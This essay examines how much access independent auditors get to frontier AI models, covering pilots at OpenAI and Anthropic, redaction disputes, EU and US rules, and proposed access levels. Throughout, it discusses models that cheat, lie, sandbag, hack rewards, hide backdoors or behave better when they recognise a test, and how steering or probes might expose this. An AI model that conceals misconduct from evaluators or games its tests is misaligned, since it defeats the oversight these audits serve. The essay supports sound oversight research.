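METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed limits, it can set its own priorities and repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI lists three kinds of access for this run: sampling from relevant checkpoints, viewing training and evaluation transcripts, and viewing records from misalignment monitoring. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment, this one of OpenAI's monitors. METR published a proposal for it in October.

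Sampling checkpoints can show when a behaviour appeared. If a model cheats on 2% of tasks at one checkpoint and 10% at the next, about 135 independent samples from each would give METR an 80% chance of detecting the difference. METR could then read the training transcripts from between the two checkpoints to see what the model had been rewarded for. It could also vary the prompts at each checkpoint to find out which prompt features trigger the cheating.

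The listed access does not include patching activations between the two checkpoints or mixing their weights, either of which could help METR find where in the model the change occurred. OpenAI mentions "elicitation experiments", which could include fine-tuning, but specifies only sampling, so METR may have to rely on prompts.

#### Transluce

Transluce is a nonprofit lab that studies AI behaviour and builds tools for examining it. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of the four. Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December, assessing how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

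Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may review raw chains of thought. It may also review selected alignment evaluations, a large number of earlier transcripts, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

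The terms allow Transluce to use "some of our own tooling and evaluations" but do not specify whether the tools may read activations. They do not mention steering, patching or fine-tuning. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can still test OpenAI's evaluations by changing their prompts, for instance to see whether a model behaves worse when a scenario looks less artificial. If it does, OpenAI's evaluation has probably underestimated the problem.

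OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If Transluce found deception in 1% of cases with a released model and 10% with an internal one, the public would learn only the first figure. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report and can hear disputes about access and redactions.

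Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI pays for compute and provides devices and workspace. It must approve each team member and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

#### Goodfire

Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of models' internal workings), is the only one of the four whose announced task is to analyse model internals. Its researchers will use the Goodfire platform to monitor and debug training runs and to work on alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make the models safer, but Goodfire will also publish some of them as the work progresses.

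Goodfire must be able to read activations or something derived from them. It may well be able to change activations too, because confirming the cause of a problem in a model is difficult without an intervention. OpenAI does not mention this ability in its description.

The arrangement could make the models safer, but it gives the public little independent evidence about them. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. He relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence. Even so, a company that helps fix a model has a reason to judge the result favorably, so another evaluator should test the repaired model.

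Goodfire's work might make it easier for OpenAI to give the other evaluators deeper access. If Goodfire's platform already runs on OpenAI's models, the two companies have probably solved many of the engineering and security problems of a research interface. OpenAI could then let Apollo or METR submit prompt pairs and steering experiments through the same system.

### What the terms allow

The table covers the access to models named in the companies' and evaluators' descriptions of the five arrangements.

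| Arrangement | Access to models | Reading activations | Changing activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools close to those of Anthropic's risk assessment team | Depends on that team's tools | Depends on that team's tools |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, with tools and compute for tests | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| METR at OpenAI | Sampling checkpoints from one training run | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
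| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, some of Transluce's own tools | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals | Yes | Not mentioned |

Evaluators may have permissions that the announcements don't mention, and they can ask for more during a pilot. But readers of their reports should not assume that an embedded evaluator has tested a causal explanation inside the model. Evaluators who attribute good behaviour to alignment rather than evaluation awareness should describe the experiment that distinguished the two.

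### Disputes over the OpenAI pilots

Critics have mostly compared the pilots with Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme "much more restrictive" than the employee-level access he had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it does not meet the pledge, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

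OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. Mowshowitz thinks that may be true, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise. The pilots may still lead to something closer to that promise. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

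Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing the scope of Apollo's assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026).

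If Meinke is right, the restriction matters a great deal for Apollo's four claims. Evidence from one part of training can disprove the claim that training did not encourage subversion, but it cannot establish the claim for the rest. It also reveals little about internal use. More staff time would not solve this, because evaluators cannot test a checkpoint they have not received. That holds even for six people working full time for four months, who have roughly 3,800 hours, about 16 times what the blue team had in the sandbagging game.

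The dispute is also evidence that Apollo's right to explain its conditions works. Under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, the public might have learned only that Apollo worked inside OpenAI for four months.

### Anthropic's redactions

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) shows that internal records are valuable but difficult to use in public. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from AI's contribution to the research.

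Access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report was important for judging what the company had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Its private central estimate was a factor just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

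The difference between just under two and two mattered because Anthropic had set a warning threshold for this kind of progress. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Evaluators need documents as well as interventions because some of the important claims are about the company. For example, no experiment on the models' activations could have revealed how Anthropic had worded its private estimate.

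Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could accelerate other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts could reasonably have drawn a different conclusion from it.

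Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that they were necessary to protect commercially sensitive information, and declined to give the committee the full report. White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions.

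The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would allow some redactions to protect intellectual property. Deciding how much to allow is harder, because if a company removes too much evidence, readers have to take the evaluator's word for the conclusion. Without a veto over the report, a company cannot suppress the conclusion, but a broad right to redact would still let it withhold most of the reasons.

Cotra (2026) raised this concern in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, before the assessment appeared. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for "auditing" in the usual sense, because it has no settled methods and companies rarely make standardised, checkable claims. Experts need to see the evidence so that they can argue about it and develop better standards. She considers third-party verification valuable, but thinks much of the discussion has put it before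 the science it depends on.

Evidence from causal interventions might be easier to publish than evidence about research speed. An evaluator could report, for example, that suppressing evaluation awareness raised misconduct from 2% to 6% over 500 tasks, while none of 19 control directions raised it above 3%. Those figures would reveal little about how to build a better model. The evaluator could leave out the layer numbers and the direction itself, and describe the prompt pairs in general terms. A company with the right to redact all non-public information could still remove the result, so the contract should protect such summary figures from redaction.

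### Doubts about independence

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic however good its access is. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would usually have a conflict of interest. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff, and that its authority depends on Anthropic's permission. Bank supervisors, to whom Amodei had compared embedded evaluators, act for a public regulator, and a bank can't simply ask them to leave.

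METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. These rules remove the most direct financial conflicts, but not the social ties or the worry that harsh findings might lead to less access next time. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold, which is evidence that it does not simply endorse the company's view, but this does not show that METR would disagree if Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement.

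The criticism that the team is understaffed is harder to rebut when evaluators need to run interventions. Six people would have to cover internal documents, training processes, incidents and interviews as well as any experiments. A steering study needs matched prompts, several controls and a check that the model's awareness fell. Permission to steer the model makes little difference if nobody on the team has time to do this work.

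Having several evaluators would address some of these doubts. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If METR ran a steering experiment at Anthropic, a second organisation could repeat it with its own prompt pairs and controls. If the results matched, the finding would depend less on trust in METR. To make this possible, Anthropic would have to give the second team the same write access and keep the same checkpoint available.

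## Rules and proposals for how much access auditors get

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators into their offices voluntarily, and could largely choose the terms. EU rules and an Illinois law now call for outside assessment of frontier developers, and six US companies have promised it. The EU's rules are the most specific about technical access. They mention activations and gradients, but are ambiguous about when an evaluator should get them.

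### EU rules

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose AI model through an API or other suitable technical means, and can also request source code. It can do so to check a developer's compliance when documents are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. A developer that withholds access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

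Other technical means could include a steering interface or a machine that runs the experts' code. But the right belongs to the Commission, so an organisation such as METR can use it only if the Commission appoints it. The article also doesn't list the operations an expert may perform, so the Commission would have to specify, for example, that its experts need to change activations as well as read them.

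The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, covers more routine evaluations. Appendix 3.4 describes the resources that evaluation teams need. In Apollo Research's summary, adequate access for in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought and, "as appropriate", activations, gradients and logits. The appendix treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 also calls for independent external evaluations, with some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

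It is less clear how much of the Appendix 3.4 list external auditors can expect. Apollo presents the list as being for in-house teams, and wants official guidelines on what external evaluators should get. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* applies the same appendix to external evaluators. On either reading, a developer could cite the words "as appropriate" to refuse access. It could reasonably say that a test of biological knowledge needs only prompts and fine-tuning. Its case would be weaker for a test of sandbagging, because Appendix 3.2 calls for methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators. Even then, "access to activations" might mean only permission to read them, and patching and steering require changing them.

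### American commitments and laws

The White House Accord, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the broadest American commitment to outside auditing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The Accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

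In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies' minimum internal standards for technical safety controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before there are standards to check. None of the deadlines Stan lists concerns access to models.

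Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment or what makes an assessor independent. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap is real. A company could keep its promise by using either an auditor who only reads policies or one who steers the model.

The government's reviews of frontier models are just as hard for outsiders to judge. They follow a voluntary framework that the companies accepted in August, and Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it.

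California's and New York's AI safety laws don't specify how much technical access auditors get. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor or to let one test a model. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which the consulting firm ML Strategies describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits. The provision that Charnock and colleagues quote requires an audit of the developer's compliance with the law. An auditor could do much of that work with documents and interviews, without running experiments on a model. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, mentions requirements on access to the audit results,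 which is different from access to the model.

Two other Californian measures from 2026 could eventually fill the gap. Under SB 813, a state agency is to convene working groups on standards for independent verifiers, and these groups could also decide what an auditor may do to a model. AB 1405 controls who may audit, by creating a register of AI auditors and barring anyone else from offering AI audits. Under Virginia's HB 797, a state commission is to recommend a licensing law, which legislators might consider in early 2027.

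Congress has not passed an audit requirement. A House discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, includes a part on independent verification. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, as a bill that would require audits of frontier companies. The government could also set access terms when it buys AI systems. Apollo suggests doing this through the evaluation frameworks for high-stakes procurement under the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act.

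### Three access levels and the EU Code

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* tries to make the EU Code's wording concrete. The Code says that "appropriate" access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. The paper matches an access level to each, and every level includes the access below it:

| Level | Model access it adds | Time | Match in the Code | Interventions it adds |
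|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, a helpful-only model, raw chain of thought, a switch for the filters | At least 20 business days | Best practice | Changing prompts and comparing versions |
| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities, filter responses | At least 20 business days | State of the art | Training on the auditor's examples |
| AL3 | Viewing and changing activations, gradients and logits; training with a custom loss; full access to the filters | More than 20 business days | More innovative | Patching, ablation, steering and custom training |

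Each level also gives the auditor more information. At AL1, for example, the auditor receives the system prompt and a list of topics the developer excluded from the training data. At AL3, the auditor receives a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal evaluation reports. The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

The paper places steering and custom-loss training in AL3, above the "state of the art", because outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on closed models. But the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. By that definition, steering already had a good claim to be state of the art in January 2026. Researchers used it widely on open models, and Anthropic had used it in a published safety assessment in 2025. If the standard depends on what developers have granted to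 outsiders, developers can prevent steering from qualifying by refusing permission.

The mapping also fits poorly with Appendix 3.4, which names activations and gradients as part of adequate access where appropriate. So the Code may already require, for some evaluations, access that the paper classes as more innovative. The paper says its levels will need updating and that using best practice or the state of the art is not always enough to comply with the Code.

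Reading activations has no clear place in the levels. The paper classifies it as grey-box access in its general list of access types but leaves it out of AL2, the grey-box level. An AL2 auditor could therefore fine-tune the model on dangerous material but could not train a probe to detect evaluation awareness. AL2 probably omits reading activations because the paper based that level on access that companies had given someone before, such as fine-tuning and log-probabilities.

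AL1 also doesn't let the auditor edit the raw chain of thought, only view it. Apollo's experiment on o3 needed an interface that let the model continue from edited text. Such an interface reveals little more than the reasoning does, so a revised AL1 could include it.

The paper suggests AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in capability and AL3 for larger ones. This suits tests of dangerous capabilities, the paper's subject, better than it suits questions about motives. A minor update could make a model better at recognising tests without making it more capable at anything else. An auditor limited to AL1 might then see better behaviour but have no way to suppress the model's recognition of the test.

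### Grading confidence instead of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. AAL-1 matches current best practice, and the report recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. The report's near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, which involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

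The amount of access should depend on the audit's scope and the assurance level it aims for. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists several kinds:

| Kind of access | What it could add to a causal experiment |
|---|---|
| Model internals | The activations and weights to change |
| Training processes | What the developer rewarded, and when |
| Compute allocation | A check on whether the developer has disclosed all its large training runs |
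| Governance records | What the company did after earlier warnings |
| Staff interviews | Known problems worth testing |

Deep access does not guarantee a high assurance level. An auditor who steers a model through the developer's interface has part of AL3, but may have to take the developer's word for which model is running. In that case, even a well-designed experiment cannot rule out deception.

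*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. A steering result, for example, assumes that the checkpoint has not changed. A developer that updates its model every month would therefore have to give the auditor deep access regularly rather than once.

### Who decides what is enough

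*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows closer scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can provide it. The disagreement is mainly about what should determine the access in a particular audit. The proposals would treat the model that refused 200 requests for help with cyberattacks differently:

| Basis for access | Could the auditor suppress "this is a test"? | Main weakness |
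|---|---|---|
| Developer's discretion | If the developer agrees | The developer can avoid unwelcome tests |
| Fixed minimum | If the minimum includes changing activations | Too little for some audits, unnecessary for others |
| Parity with internal evaluators | If the developer's own evaluators used steering | A developer that tests less owes less |
| The claim under test | If the claim depends on why the model refused | Someone has to decide what the claim requires |

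#### Developer's discretion

Developers usually decide who gets access and in what form (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026). They can defend this by arguing that each permission takes staff time and may expose secrets, that they know best what their systems can support, and that an outside rule might require an interface nobody could build before the next release.

The investigation of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how discretion over access can fail. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, so they could not even change a prompt to test an explanation of what it had done. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

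*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in many early assessments that companies called external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and in some cases could veto publication. Researchers who test models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends legal protection for good-faith research. This protection would help with black-box tests of public products but would not give researchers access to activations that the developer keeps on its own servers.

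#### A minimum with parity

Apollo and AVERI proposed combining a fixed minimum with access parity. The minimum would give every external evaluator access to the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and the relevant tools. Parity would also give them functionally equivalent access to whatever the developer's internal evaluations relied on. A developer could refuse only by showing that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative would work as well.

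Developers would find it hard to reject parity, meaning the same access for external auditors as for their own staff, as impractical, because their staff already use the tools. Parity also helps outsiders check published results. If a company reports that suppressing evaluation awareness hardly changed a model's behaviour, an external auditor could repeat the test.

But parity doesn't help an auditor where the developer ran no internal test. A company that never steers its models would not have to provide a steered version, and one that wanted to limit outside scrutiny could do less testing of its own. The fixed minimum solves only part of this problem. Apollo and AVERI describe access to activations as a way to detect what a model represents, which requires only reading them. They ask for steerable endpoints only where the developer has already used steering to reduce a model's awareness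 of being tested. Auditors need to change activations to run causal experiments inside the model, but under this proposal their ability to do so would depend mostly on parity.

The phrase "functionally equivalent" could also permit weak access, such as an endpoint that offers only the developer's own steering direction. A minimum that included the right to submit prompt pairs would prevent this and would also cover developers that had never used steering.

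#### The claim under test

AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, ties access to the purpose of the evaluation. Under the standard, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). It also recommends giving them relevant information such as system prompts, internal results and known vulnerabilities.

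AEF-1 recommends fine-tuning access for models that users can fine-tune. "Sufficient" access could also include fine-tuning a closed model to look for hidden abilities, depending on how the auditor and the developer define the characteristic under test.

Experiments by Goyal and colleagues support matching access to the task. The researchers trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying each network's size, the number of queries it got and how much of the audited model it could see.

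In the first audit, the auditing networks estimated a simple classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average outputs for two groups of people. Access to the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. For the larger networks, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. This makes sense because the networks can estimate each group's average output better with more queries.

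In the second, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced a classifier's response with its response to a different input. Networks that saw only the yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. They did better when they could see the logit and some of the hidden layers. The hidden layer nearest the input was especially useful, probably because it kept information about the input that later layers had lost.

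The third audit looked for lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues scored the audit by how often it ranked a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. With 3,000 transcripts, the average score was 0.90 without access to hidden layers and 0.98 with access to one. With one layer but only 100 transcripts, it was 0.92. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average.

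These results are evidence against a fixed rule that access to more layers is always better. They also suggest that a developer could sometimes offer more queries instead of access to internals. But extra queries did not make up for the missing access at all in the second audit, and made up for only part of it in the third. Whether the substitution works also depends on the model. Full access raised the lie-detection score by 0.21 for the Mistral model but by only 0.08 for Gemma, whose text alone was more revealing.

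The lie detectors also did much worse on new kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some lies more access lowered the score. The detectors were trained on models that followed instructions to lie, so they may have learned to detect the instruction rather than the lying.

Two of the three audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and all three tested only read access, so the results don't show how much an auditor gains by changing activations. They do support Goyal and colleagues' broader recommendation to set access, data and computing power together for each audit objective.

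Under this approach, the parties may disagree about how much access a claim requires. A developer could say that its model "refuses harmful requests", which an auditor can test with prompts. If the developer claims that the model would still refuse when it did not suspect a test, the auditor has a much stronger case for steering. A developer could also avoid deeper audits by making narrower claims.

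A sensible rule would combine these proposals by guaranteeing a minimum level of access for every audit and letting the auditor request more by naming the claim and the experiment. The developer could refuse only with written reasons, which the auditor could publish. This would extend the burden of proof in Apollo and AVERI's parity proposal to experiments that the developer has never run. A regulator or another neutral body would have to settle disputes, because a developer that settled them itself would have almost as much discretion as before.

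### Time, computing power and skill

Even AL3 access is of little use to an auditor with too little time. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In a week or two, an auditor can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

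The developer may keep changing the model during a longer evaluation, so an auditor who spends 20 days on one version may describe a model that the developer never releases. The auditor could develop the experiment on an early checkpoint and repeat the most important parts on the final one, which requires access at both stages.

Limits on computing power can be just as restrictive as a short deadline. Suppose an auditor wants to compare one test direction with 19 random ones, at three strengths, on 200 agent tasks:

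20 directions × 3 strengths × 200 tasks = 12,000 runs

If each run takes an hour, the experiment takes 10 days of continuous running when the developer allows 50 runs at once, and 100 days when it allows only five. A rule that allows steering but doesn't cover computing power could leave the auditor unable to run proper controls. The auditor could save time by testing fewer steering strengths or choosing the most informative tasks, but would need some spare runs to find out which those are.

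More access can sometimes save auditors time, as log-probabilities do for one-word answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* acknowledges this but warns that the different aspects of access do not appear to be interchangeable. More time will not help auditors find a well-hidden backdoor if they can't use the method needed to find it, and deeper access usually takes more time to use.

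The auditor also needs to know how to design and interpret the experiments. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while professional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone for every part of an assessment. A firm that mainly audits company controls might be well prepared for the compliance audit in Illinois but unable to tell a real steering effect from damage to the model. California's new register could distinguish between these specialities, so that developers would know what kind of work each auditor can do.
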